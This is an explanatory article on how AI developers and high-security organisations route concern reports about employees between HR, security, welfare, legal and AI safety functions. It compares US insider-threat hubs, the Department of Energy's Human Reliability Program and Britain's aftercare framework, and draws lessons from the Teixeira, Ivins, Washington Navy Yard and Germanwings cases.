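# Concern reports about staff at AI developers: how security, HR and safety functions share them or keep them apart

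## What is a concern report about a member of staff, and who receives it?

A concern report is any report that a member of staff may be breaking rules, in difficulty, or a danger to people or to the organisation. It can be a formal complaint, a call to a hotline or a remark to a manager over lunch. Every large employer receives such reports. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general AI models (e.g. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), receive them about people with access to some of the world's most valuable software.

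People who worry about a colleague seldom notice the same thing or tell the same department. Suppose a manager at an AI developer tells human resources (HR) that an engineer's work has slipped and that she quarrels with the team. A friend worried about the engineer's drinking calls the company's counselling line. Someone in finance mentions to compliance that she seems to be advising a foreign start-up and has never declared it. The security team has a log entry for a large download she made at two in the morning. Each of these is unremarkable by itself, but together they could describe a theft in preparation, or a woman whose marriage is ending and who works at night because she cannot sleep. Nobody at the company has all four pieces of information needed to tell which.

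In some organisations in a British study of insider cases, one section knew about an employee's worrying behaviour and did not tell the others, according to *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), a guide from NPSA, the UK's national authority for physical and personnel security. The delay let some employees begin doing harm and let others continue for longer. In the United States, security staff typically see and analyse HR's data only after an incident, according to *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020) by INSA, a trade association for the intelligence and security industry.

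A criminal case at OpenAI illustrates how signs about one employee can be spread across teams. Federal prosecutors accuse an engineer of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, where the company's security team found it on 30 September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that cameras had caught him near the room, that he had asked an internal productivity tool where the leadership met, and that a venture capital firm in Riyadh counted him among its venture partners. At many companies, camera footage, query logs and outside interests belong to three different teams. But these were records rather than warnings from colleagues, and hindsight makes them look more connected than they would have in August. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have said they are "not aware of any" evidence of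 espionage, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

### The kinds of report

Conduct reports allege harassment, bullying, fraud or theft. They concern something that has already happened, usually with a victim or a loss, so an investigator may be able to establish the facts. Welfare reports are about distress, illness, addiction or debt. They allege no wrongdoing, and the person reporting generally wants the colleague to get help. They may also be very common. The insider-threat director of one large US government contractor told INSA that 90 percent of reports there concerned credit problems and debt.

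Security reports cover unusual access to systems, mishandled data and undisclosed foreign contacts. The person reported may be a spy's target who has done nothing wrong. In training, OpenAI has told staff about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. A colleague might notice such a friendship and report it.

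Threats of violence are more urgent than the rest because the harm may be hours away. Breaches of AI safety rules are the kind most specific to this industry. For example, a researcher might skip a required test, switch off a safeguard, or run a model outside the prescribed environment.

The kinds of concern report overlap. INSA counts harassment and intimidation as workplace violence, while many HR departments would file them under conduct. The cybersecurity company Trellix's *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) groups risk indicators under headings that include job performance, technical activity, finances, alcohol and personal conduct. Under that policy, the security team would treat a friend's worry about someone's drinking as a risk indicator, although a counsellor would treat the same worry as welfare information.

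Security staff have their own terms for the more serious concerns. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, which includes all employees and many contractors. Insider threat is the danger that an insider will use that access to cause harm through theft, sabotage, leaking or violence. INSA's wider definition includes accidents. An insider-threat programme is the people, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to insider threats.

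In 2014, NPSA defined an insider as someone who exploited their access or intended to. NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* now applies the term to anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access. NPSA's *Changes to Insider Risk Definitions* explains that the old definition failed to separate the wider workforce from the few who become a threat. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, published by the London defence institute RUSI in 2025, security specialist Paul Martin finds no fault with the logic of the change but thinks that careless use of the new definition could suggest to staff that no one can be trusted.

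### The functions that receive them

A worried colleague can usually choose where to report a concern. NPSA tells line managers to take a concern to the security team, HR, welfare or the vetting department, which checks staff backgrounds. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) names seven possible recipients for a misconduct report, from the employee's own manager to security investigators. What happens next depends a good deal on who receives the report, because these functions have different jobs and powers. The division of responsibilities below is typical, though companies vary.

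| Function | Whom it serves | What it may do to the employee | Records it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR, including employee relations (the part that investigates complaints and conduct at work) | The company as employer, with an obligation to treat staff fairly | Warn, suspend or dismiss; arrange leave or support | Reviews, complaints, discipline, absence |
| Security | The company's people, premises, systems and information | Cut off access, monitor accounts, interview, call the police | Badge and network logs, camera footage, past incidents |
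| Compliance | The company, and the board that answers for it | Open an investigation, recommend discipline | Hotline reports, declared outside interests, case files |
| Legal | The company alone | Direct an investigation, advise on dismissal or a lawsuit | Confidential legal advice, interview notes |
| Occupational health | The employee as patient; the employer on fitness for work | Recommend adjustments or time off; no discipline | Medical notes, normally closed to managers |
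| Safety function (staff responsible for risks from the AI models, as distinct from workplace safety) | The company, and the public whom its models could harm | Little directly; judges how serious a breach was | Test results, risk assessments, release decisions |

HR and security first conflict over timing. Fair treatment means eventually telling the engineer what her colleagues allege and hearing her side. A security team that suspects theft would rather wait, because she could delete the evidence once she knows. Security also wants information before there is any allegation. In *Human Resources' Role in Preventing Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks HR to pass on concerning changes in behaviour, and its warning signs include conflicts with supervisors and missed security training. If HR forwards every quarrel with a supervisor, it will report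 many people who only had a bad supervisor. NPSA itself wants investigators to be fair and objective, partly because any hint of unfairness weakens the employer's case if the employee goes to a tribunal.

The conflict is sharper for health staff, because their service depends on confidentiality. People tell a counsellor about drinking or debt on the understanding that it goes no further. If they expect security to hear of it, some will stop going, and the company loses both the chance to help and the information it wanted to share. Advocates of joined-up programmes reply that these programmes are also meant to help staff. INSA argues that counselling or financial advice can turn a troubled employee away from destructive behaviour. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, published by the country's intelligence service, NZSIS, recommends insider-threat programmes both to spot threats early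 and to support vulnerable staff. Troubled staff may well need that support, but they may be less willing to accept it from a team that can also take away their access.

Lawyers act for the company, even when they interview an employee who finds them sympathetic. They have reason to limit what colleagues write down and circulate, because a court may later order the company to produce it. Compliance staff focus more on rules, and may lose interest in a report once they have settled whether somebody broke one. Often only safety staff can judge whether a skipped test mattered, but they may work beside the researcher who skipped it.

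### Reports about a person, and reports about the company

Some reports don't accuse anyone. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI employees were telling the company's leaders that security was lax and that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They were complaining about how the company ran itself. Similarly, an AI safety concern is about harm that a model, or a decision about it, could cause, rather than about a colleague's conduct.

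The same act can be both misconduct and a safety concern. OpenAI's policy classes an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. It also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and containing severe risks from its models, as an example of an AI safety concern. If a researcher bypassed a test that company policy requires before a model's release, a colleague could honestly report it as either.

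The heading a report is filed under affects which questions get answered. Misconduct investigators ask who did it and whether they meant to, while staff who review an AI safety concern ask whether the model is fit for release and whether the right people decided on enough information. If the researcher skipped the test because a director had fixed the launch date, a misconduct inquiry may end with the researcher punished and the date unchanged. If the researcher has quietly disabled three tests in a year, staff reviewing the model may repair the tests without ever asking about the researcher.

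### Narrow teams and integrated threat teams

One of two opposite ways to handle concern reports is to use narrow teams. A narrow team is a small group that handles one kind of report and shares its content only when a stated condition, the referral threshold, is met. For example, a counsellor might have to alert security on hearing a credible threat to kill someone, and otherwise say nothing. Content that doesn't meet the threshold stays behind a firewall, which is a rule or technical barrier that stops one function from seeing what another holds.

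An integrated threat team is one group, drawn from security, HR, legal and other functions, that sees reports from all of them and assesses them together. In January 2026, CISA recommended such a team to operators of critical infrastructure, including operations and information technology staff, and outside clinicians or police where needed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* notes that, even with an integrated team, CISA wants strict confidentiality and sharing only with those who need to know. Some programmes, notably in the US government, go further and run a hub, a central office that receives data continuously from other departments and analyses it.

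With narrow teams, HR puts the engineer on an improvement plan, the counsellor books another appointment, compliance sends a form about outside work, and security decides the download was within her duties and closes the case. This gives her months to continue if she is stealing, but it also means that security never learns about her drinking if she is innocent. An integrated team sees all four pieces of information together within days. It can then restrict her access before she copies anything else, or learn from her manager that he requested the download. But her employer now also has a file linking her drinking to her foreign client, and some of the people who have read it may have a say in her next promotion.

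NPSA makes the best argument for joining reports up. It considers any single indicator extremely unlikely to identify a potential insider threat reliably. Only clusters of behaviour may justify concern, and even then there may be an innocent explanation. Teams cannot see a cluster if the reports that form it are split between them. But a cluster is only as reliable as the signs in it, and Martin points to a shortage of solid evidence about which behaviours come before harm. He thinks some published lists of warning signs rest on little more than guesswork. Pooling signs of that quality could mostly produce false positives, people wrongly flagged as threats. INSA attributes false positives to haste and partial knowledge, which would mean that HR's fuller picture protects innocent staff, as it might well in the engineer's case. However, INSA bases this claim on testimony from people who run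 insider threat programmes, and it does not count the people they wrongly suspected.

If a frontier AI developer misses a threat from an insider, the first thing it could lose is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and could run it, potentially without any of the developer's safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant routes to such a theft. Screening at the hiring stage will not catch them all, because in NPSA's study people who had no malicious intent when they joined committed three-quarters of the insider acts. Insiders can also steal other secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. Sabotage is harder to document. The *Trojans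 in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites an intern who allegedly tampered with the training of a model, but says that information on the incident is limited. People at these companies also fear violence, but the threats against OpenAI and Anthropic staff in Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* came from outsiders.

Any arrangement also needs the trust of staff, because it depends on them for reports. NPSA cautions that excessive security measures can alienate employees. AI developers have a particular reason to heed this, because NPSA's 2014 list of circumstances that can make an employee vulnerable includes dissent, ethical concerns and approaches by journalists. A conscientious researcher who objects to a launch could match all three. AIWI, which advises AI company staff on raising concerns, already tells them to consider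 how much they trust their employer and how independent its reporting channel is before they report internally. Researchers who expect a safety complaint to end up in a threat file have good reason to keep it to themselves or take it outside the company.

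## How do high-security organisations join their reports up?

Governments faced the problem of scattered reports well before AI developers did, because they employ people who handle state secrets and nuclear weapons. Most of these people hold a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, and they accept close scrutiny to keep it. US agencies with classified networks use hubs to gather reports about cleared staff. At US nuclear weapons sites, supervisors, doctors, psychologists and security staff each assess the same worker, and some pass on little more than a conclusion. Britain tells companies with cleared staff to connect HR, welfare and security, and a government body decides who keeps a clearance.

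### How a US hub gets its information

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing a large cache of leaked US documents. The order requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run an insider-threat programme. It also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, led jointly by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write common rules. A national policy and 26 minimum standards followed in November 2012. The task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains these texts.

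Each agency head must name a senior official to be responsible for the programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) says this official must be able to deal with the heads of other departments as a peer, because the official will be negotiating with them for their data.

The minimum standards require security and counterintelligence to give the programme their personnel security files, polygraph reports, building access records, travel records, foreign contact reports and financial disclosures. Network security staff must provide audit data, print logs and records of unauthorised USB drives. HR must provide personnel, payroll and disciplinary files and requests to do outside work, as far as the programme needs them to clarify or resolve a case. Access should be regular, timely and, if possible, electronic.

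The task force also lists HR records that may be useful to a hub, including court-ordered pay deductions, complaints about lateness, equal opportunity complaints, and records of substance abuse and mental health. It notes that laws restrict the sharing of personnel information and tells programmes to work out the limits with their lawyers. Even so, insider-threat analysts could end up reading an employee's discrimination complaint.

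Some information stays with its holder until the hub asks for it. Agencies must have a written procedure for requesting particularly sensitive records, such as those of law enforcement or of the inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the agency. The senior official may have to make the request in person. In some agencies, if the head of the employee assistance programme, which provides counselling, refuses to release something, a more senior official makes the final decision. In the engineer's case from the previous section, the counsellors would keep the friend's call about her drinking from the hub, but someone above them could release it.

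Departments must also send information to the hub without being asked once it reaches a written referral threshold. The task force advises hubs to draw up these thresholds with the departments that will apply them, and to weigh the value of each indicator against the number of reports it will generate. US hubs therefore use referral thresholds much as narrow teams do, but they can also look for information when no threshold has been met.

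A small agency can meet the requirement for a hub with a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting, while the biggest hubs have dozens of staff and automatic data feeds. Some hubs employ behavioural scientists to help interpret what the analysts see. The task force generally favours automation but warns that too much irrelevant data can hide important details.

The hub also restricts access to its own information. Its electronic channel for reports doesn't count as secure if counterintelligence or law enforcement staff outside the programme can read what comes in. Many hubs make their own staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and several have supervisors, peers or outsiders check what the analysts look at. The task force is especially firm that IT staff should not learn what triggers an alert, because they have the most access and so need extra monitoring.

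### From alert to inquiry to referral

Jeremey Sellen, a US Navy lieutenant, mapped the daily work of a hub, drawing partly on an interview about practice at the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that then oversaw security at contractors. Sellen (2016), in *Insider Threat Data Sharing*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. Software on the employee's computer compares each action with a set of rules. If an action matches, the software flags it and gives it a priority.
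2. An analyst reviews the alert. If it looks innocent, the analyst clears it with a comment, and can request a change to the rules so that the same harmless act stops raising alarms.
3. If the alert looks suspicious, the analyst can ask a supervisor to review it, to bring in an expert, or to put the employee under enhanced monitoring, such as full video of what happens on the screen.
4. Before anything goes above the supervisor, the analyst turns it into a case, adding whatever other sources can provide.
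5. An expert, for example in psychology or security, may consult sensitive records that the analyst cannot see, and returns the file with an opinion.
6. The supervisor sends the case to the employee's own managers, or to the senior official, who can approve a referral to the FBI or another law enforcement agency.

On classified networks, the software in the first step must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, copy files and collect the full content of emails and chats. The Defense Security Service estimated that its analyst received 700 to 1,000 alerts almost every week, each taking from under a minute to about five minutes to review. Sellen calculated that, at two minutes each, even 700 alerts would take more than four and a half hours a day. An analyst with two minutes to review the engineer's late-night download has no time to find out whether she is having problems in her marriage.

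Reports from people go through fewer steps. When HR emails the hub about someone, the analyst normally opens a case or asks for enhanced monitoring straight away. This is efficient if the report is sound, but it also means a manager's complaint about a difficult employee could lead to the hub recording everything on that employee's screen, with the hub supervisor's judgement as the only check.

Agencies must write down in advance how they will respond to alerts, and must document every matter and resolve it in good time. Some hubs open a preliminary inquiry when concern reaches a designated level, using either their own staff or trained investigators from elsewhere in the agency. Under section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1995, an agency must tell the FBI immediately of any sign that classified information may have gone to a foreign power without authorisation. Lesser matters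 can go back to security, HR, the inspector general or the employee assistance programme. The task force adds that most agencies track what happens to the cases they refer outside, and that many have the receiving offices report back to the hub.

HR data can also end a matter early by providing an innocent explanation for conduct that looks odd on a network log, which is partly why the task force values it. The engineer's job description, for example, might explain her download.

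### What cleared staff agree to, and what they can contest

All cleared employees sign an agreement accepting that the agency may monitor their activity on any of its networks, classified or not, and may use that activity against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Banners on the network repeat the warning and state that users have no expectation of privacy. This consent is limited, because an employee who refuses to sign is unlikely to keep a job that requires access.

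If the hub's inquiry leads to an interview, the agency usually gives a Garrity warning, named after a 1967 Supreme Court case. Under the typical wording, the interview is voluntary where answers could implicate the employee in a crime. The agency cannot discipline the employee solely for refusing to answer, but it may consider their silence as evidence.

The minimum standards give employees no right to learn that a hub has looked at them, or to contest what it concluded. The Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals, helps somewhat. It requires agencies to publish a notice describing each system of records, including how people can ask whether it holds anything about them and how they can challenge what it holds. But the task force says a number of agencies have written exemptions into those notices to protect sensitive activities. The executive order creates no rights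 enforceable in court. An employee whom a hub monitors and then clears may therefore never find out.

Employees gain formal rights when the government moves to revoke their clearance. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, entitles them to written reasons, a chance to reply, a lawyer at their own expense and an appeal to a high-level panel. By then the hub has finished its work, and its file has shaped the case.

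Before that point, protection depends on the programme's own restraint. The standards require agencies to consult lawyers and privacy officials, limit access to the hub's records, and have designated officials review compliance. The task force also recommends best practices that agencies may choose among, such as deleting sensitive information after a fixed period unless someone has linked it to a threat, and having a person review any step that could harm the employee. The order forbids the bodies it created, and the activities it directs, from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

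### Contractors, the Pentagon's central office and PM-12

Private companies that do classified work must run insider-threat programmes too. The duty dates from a May 2016 change to the government's operating manual for contractors, which is now a regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. A company must appoint a senior official for insider threats, train its cleared staff, and gather, integrate and report information that points to a potential or actual threat. It must report adverse information about cleared employees to the government, but should not pass on rumour. It must also report suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI. An AI developer with cleared staff would generally owe these duties for those staff, and could apply different rules to the rest of its workforce.

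This adds a gap between organisations. A contractor's HR department may know something the agency's hub needs, or the other way round. The task force doesn't specify how they should share such information, but it gives agencies a list of questions to settle, including how the contractor's senior official will deal with the agency's programme and how access rules apply to information the company holds.

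The Defense Department has the same problem internally, since its military services and agencies run their own hubs. After the Washington Navy Yard shooting of 2013, it created a central office, the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC). Hubs across the department send DITMAC only the cases that meet set thresholds, and it analyses them together and tracks how the hubs respond. A central office matters most when an employee leaves one part of the department under suspicion and joins another, because the new employer's hub would otherwise have no record of the earlier concerns. Sellen found that differences in data structures and software made it hard for hubs to share information, and argued that every hub would detect more if they could overcome this.

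Organisations without classified work can find a shorter version of the model in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control PM-12 calls for an insider-threat programme with a cross-discipline team to handle incidents, and the proposed SL5 security standard for AI developers uses this control. NIST considers HR records especially important, citing compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before some types of insider crime. It suggests using these signs to decide whom to monitor more closely. Paul Martin is much less confident in such warning signs. NIST also acknowledges that this use of HR records could raise significant privacy concerns, and wants lawyers and the official responsible for privacy to take part.

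PM-12 does not specify who on the team may read which records. The minimum standards give the hub access to nearly everything, while the nuclear weapons programme restricts access more.

### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, runs a separate scheme for its most dangerous jobs. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR Part 712) covers people who can reach large quantities of weapons-usable material, who work on nuclear explosives, or who know the weak points in how these are transported. Managers can nominate other jobs that could cause comparable damage, but they must first check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the scheme's scrutiny unnecessary, and adopt those controls where practicable.

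Workers in these jobs already hold a "Q" clearance, the department's highest. They must also sign releases and waivers that allow the department to collect and circulate information about them. They take a drug test and an alcohol test when they join and random ones at least every 12 months. Some also have a counterintelligence evaluation, possibly with a polygraph. Each year, several people review every worker:

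| Reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Conduct and performance, from personal knowledge | The programme's management official, if there is a concern |
| Psychologist | An interview each year, plus a written test on entry and every third year | Only the programme physician or the site's medical director |
| Physician | Health, medication, test results and the psychologist's findings | The medical director, who makes a recommendation to the management official |
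| Management official | Results of the supervisor's review, the medical assessment, and drug and alcohol tests | The certifying official |
| Security specialist | The worker's personnel security file | The certifying official |

The certifying official, who is the senior federal manager at the site or that manager's delegate, decides whether the worker may continue. The security specialist must also assess any security concern under the separate rules for clearances. Even if the clearance process resolves the concern in the worker's favour, the certifying official can still weigh it when deciding on the worker's place in the programme.

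The psychologist's findings have the strongest protection. A supervisor who suspects that someone is depressed can ask for an evaluation, but the evaluation stays among the medical staff. Security staff can tell the doctors about any behavioural or mental health issues they find in a personnel file, and the doctors may not pass that information to the supervisor. The medical staff mostly share only a judgement about whether the worker is fit for particular work. The employer must give the doctors an analysis of the worker's tasks before they begin the evaluation, to help them make that judgement.

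The protection has gaps. A physician who decides that a certified worker no longer meets the requirements must tell the management official immediately and explain in writing within 24 hours, and the regulation doesn't limit how much of the diagnosis the explanation may contain. The medical process that the physician oversees also includes health counselling, so a worker who confides in a counsellor is talking to the medical service that judges whether the worker is fit to continue.

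Workers must tell the medical staff at once about any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. They must also report any behaviour they notice in a certified colleague that could suggest unreliability. The regulation's examples range from threats of violence to moodiness, recurring money trouble and unusual stress. Workers can report to a supervisor, the management official or the medical staff, so the engineer's friend could take the worry about her drinking to a doctor who might be able to help, without telling her boss.

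Rules like these could discourage people from seeking treatment, because they must disclose it. The department tries to offset this by letting workers return after they complete an approved rehabilitation programme for drugs or alcohol, subject to three years of counselling and unannounced tests. But coming forward is still a risk, because the regulation requires any doubt about eligibility to be resolved against the individual.

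### Temporary removal and appeal

A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must immediately stop the worker's sensitive duties. The worker cannot enter the areas where the material is kept, even with an escort. The supervisor must inform the management official within 24 hours. The official directs a temporary removal and has five business days to notify the worker in writing. The official can also start the process after an annual evaluation or on a doctor's recommendation.

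The regulation defines temporary removal as a precaution, not a finding that the worker is unfit, and removal alone is not grounds for cutting pay or benefits. This makes it much easier for an employer to act on a weak signal. Employers often do nothing when the only alternative is to suspend someone in disgrace.

If the management official concludes that the worker still meets the requirements, the supervisor reinstates the worker. Otherwise the management official writes a chronology of the case for the certifying official, who can order reinstatement, extend the removal while the worker completes treatment or other steps, or recommend revoking the certification. The site manager decides whether to revoke it. Government lawyers check the report on which that decision is based, and the worker receives the reasons in writing, although the manager can withhold parts that the law exempts from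 disclosure.

The worker then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing. A separate part of the department, the Office of Hearings and Appeals, appoints an administrative judge, who can issue subpoenas and takes testimony under oath. The worker can bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, including people who gave written statements, as far as national security permits. A colleague who reported the worker may therefore have to answer questions about the report. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to an under secretary of the department, whose ruling is final.

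These rights are far more extensive than those a hub gives the people it investigates, but the worker starts at a disadvantage. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), which revised the regulation, clarified who has to prove what at the hearing. Under the current text, the worker must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge cannot consider evidence that the worker has reformed since the manager's decision, and must resolve any doubt in favour of security or safety. A worker who loses certification for refusing to cooperate gets no hearing and can only ask the same manager to reconsider.

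The programme's long-term future is slightly uncertain. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made the programme's regulation expire after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections but kept a companion proposal with the same goal (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026).

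### Britain's link between monitoring and welfare

British companies that sponsor staff for security clearances follow a looser scheme, the Personnel Reliability Framework. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* sets out its requirements. The centre, which the Ministry of Defence hosts, began bringing companies into the scheme in late 2021 and assesses them every three years.

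The framework's central idea is aftercare, the continuing monitoring and support of people after they receive a clearance. A company must have policies for reporting anything that may affect someone's clearance, including security incidents, disciplinary matters, travel to certain countries, and marriage or divorce. It must also have a policy on which behaviours it monitors, how it monitors them and what happens to the information. The methods can include software, financial checks and training line managers to recognise worrying behaviour.

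HR and welfare staff must work with security on handling incidents, identifying risks and writing policy. The company has to show how it links security, welfare and HR cases so that UK Security Vetting gets the information it needs to judge whether someone should keep a clearance. Line managers and colleagues, whether or not they hold clearances, need a clear way to report suspicious behaviour.

Under the American minimum standards, HR mainly supplies data to the hub. The British framework gives welfare staff a more active role. Under it, a company's health and welfare programmes should support cleared employees and help them stay eligible for clearance, and its disciplinary policy should be integral to its welfare and security policies. If the engineer worked for a British defence company, her manager might learn of the divorce through aftercare and arrange help with her debts before anyone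 treated them as a weakness a spy could exploit.

But the welfare team may pass on what she tells them. The company must report signs that someone is no longer suitable for a clearance, and under the framework each company largely decides what counts as a sign and how much detail to send. The Industry Security Assurance Centre also expects arrangements to vary with company size. A small firm might have one person handling both welfare and security, while a large one could keep separate case files and share only summaries. A welfare officer has much less guidance on sharing information than a psychologist in the American nuclear programme, who knows which two people may see the results.

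UK Security Vetting gives vetting records a higher protective marking once they are gathered together, so companies must keep a register of their cleared staff and any aftercare activity on an accredited computer system. Employees can report changes in their lives directly to UK Security Vetting instead of through the company's security team. The engineer can therefore meet her obligations without first telling her employer about her divorce, though the employer may learn of it by other means.

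The framework's standards on monitoring and discipline set out what employers should do but contain no appeal procedure. An employee who loses a clearance appeals through the vetting system, first internally and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body that advises the government on whether the decision should stand. If the company also dismisses the employee, an employment tribunal handles that dispute separately.

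## What went wrong when warnings stayed in separate hands?

Some of the American arrangements above, such as the Pentagon's central analysis office, began after an attack or a leak, when official inquiries found that people had already known something worrying about the person responsible. Five inquiries are especially useful for tracing who knew what. They cover two shootings at US military sites, the 2001 anthrax letters, the crash of a Germanwings airliner and a leak of American intelligence.

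Warnings can fail at three points. People may notice something and never report it, they may report it to a function that doesn't share it with others who need it, or it may reach people with the power to act who do nothing or too little. In the engineer's case, the friend might stay silent about her drinking, compliance might hear about the foreign start-up and never tell security, or security might know everything and still close the case. An integrated threat team directly fixes only the second kind of failure, because it still depends on people reporting what they notice and can still misjudge what it receives.

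### Not reported: Teixeira and Ivins

In April 2023 the authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts, for sharing top-secret information, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group on Discord. He pleaded guilty the following year. The Air Force inspector general concluded in December 2023 that people in his unit had known he was seeking out intelligence and had failed to take proper action, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). There were at least four such security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, and the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty.

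The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the leaks themselves. People around him saw only a young man taking too much interest in secrets, which might have been curiosity. Some of those who knew most withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact.

That fear complicates the case for joined-up programmes. Colleagues who don't trust security to respond sensibly may trust a larger group even less, since a remark to one office would then reach several. Federal agencies had also run compulsory insider-threat programmes for more than a decade without solving the problem. Teixeira's unit had information that could have stopped him sooner, but it stayed in the unit.

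In the anthrax case, the person who failed to report was the suspect, Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. The FBI concluded that he alone had prepared and mailed the anthrax that killed five people and sickened 17 in the autumn of 2001. He killed himself in 2008 after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2009, according to CBS News, a federal judge secretly authorised a nine-member panel of psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two Red Cross officials to study the case. The judge also gave the panel access to Ivins's sealed psychiatric records.

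The panel concluded in 2011 that Ivins had shown signs of instability for decades and should never have had a security clearance. He had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms, and officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). But the panel found that his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record" and that staff could have found it if they had pursued it, according to Good Morning America.

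The Army therefore asked Ivins to disclose on a form something that could end his career, and apparently nobody compared his answers with his records. An integrated team would have helped only if it could ask for medical information, or if a doctor with access to the records could tell it whether he was fit for the work. The US nuclear weapons programme uses the second arrangement.

### Reported but not passed on: the Washington Navy Yard

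On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician, used a valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard with a sawn-off shotgun hidden on him. He killed 12 people and wounded four before police shot him dead. He worked for The Experts, a subcontractor to HP Enterprise Services on a contract to maintain Navy networks. The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) gives an unusually detailed timeline of what his employer knew.

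On 4 August, Alexis phoned the company's project coordinator from an airport to complain that a stranger was making fun of him and making him angry. The coordinator spent 20 minutes calming him down and told the programme team the next morning. Two days later, from a hotel on the naval station at Newport, Rhode Island, Alexis told the company's travel coordinator that three people had followed him there. He believed they were talking about him through the walls and using a machine to keep him awake.

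Base police came to the hotel more than once. They learned that he had taken his bed apart to look for someone hiding under it, and they saw a microphone he had taped to the ceiling to record the people he thought were pursuing him. He told officers that he had a chip in his head. The police did not take him into protective custody because they thought he was neither a threat nor in need of immediate care. That evening the hotel's desk clerk wrote in the log that the travel coordinator had called and was very worried that he could harm others.

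Late that night Alexis's programme manager, her manager and the company's security officer discussed him on a conference call. They decided to bring him back to Fort Worth, and the programme manager told him to rest. The security officer cancelled the notice authorising his visit to the Newport site. But the company did not tell the government, although its contract required it to report adverse information about cleared staff. HP Enterprise Services, whose supervisors had also seen worrying behaviour, didn't report him either. Alexis kept his clearance, and within six weeks he was working at the Navy Yard.

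The managers seem to have treated Alexis as an unwell employee who needed a break, which was a humane but limited response. The rules also told contractors not to pass on rumour, and some of the managers' information was second-hand. However, the Navy found that the company's leaders chose not to report him despite their concern that he might hurt someone. The Los Angeles Times article *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014) also describes a meeting the company's executives held about him several weeks before the shooting.

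Because the security officer was on the call, the company had in effect assembled a small integrated team. The security officer and the people who ran the project shared what they knew within hours, but they failed to tell anyone who could revoke his clearance.

Information about Alexis had failed to get through several times before. In 2004 police in Seattle arrested him after he shot out the tyres of a car. When he joined the Navy three years later, he told a clearance investigator that he had "deflated" them, and there is no sign that the background check for his enlistment uncovered the gun. Seattle was on a list of 450 police departments that did not cooperate with federal background investigators, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014). The official who cleared Alexis noted questions about his conduct, finances and criminal history, but judged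 that they posed no security concern at the time. Only officials in the same office could read that note. Most users of the database saw only the level and date of his clearance.

His squadron then dealt with two more arrests, one of them for firing a gun, and with a drunken leap from some stairs that broke his ankle. It told the clearance office about none of these. In fairness to his commanders, the authorities dropped or dismissed the charges after both arrests, and the squadron withdrew a punishment for drunkenness for lack of evidence. But the Navy's rules required the squadron to forward even unproved accusations. A commander may think this unjust, but the clearance office can only notice a run of such accusations if somebody forwards them.

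### Reported but not passed on: Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Weeks earlier, a doctor had urged Lubitz to go to a psychiatric hospital, but nobody told his employer, according to RNZ's (2016) summary of the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

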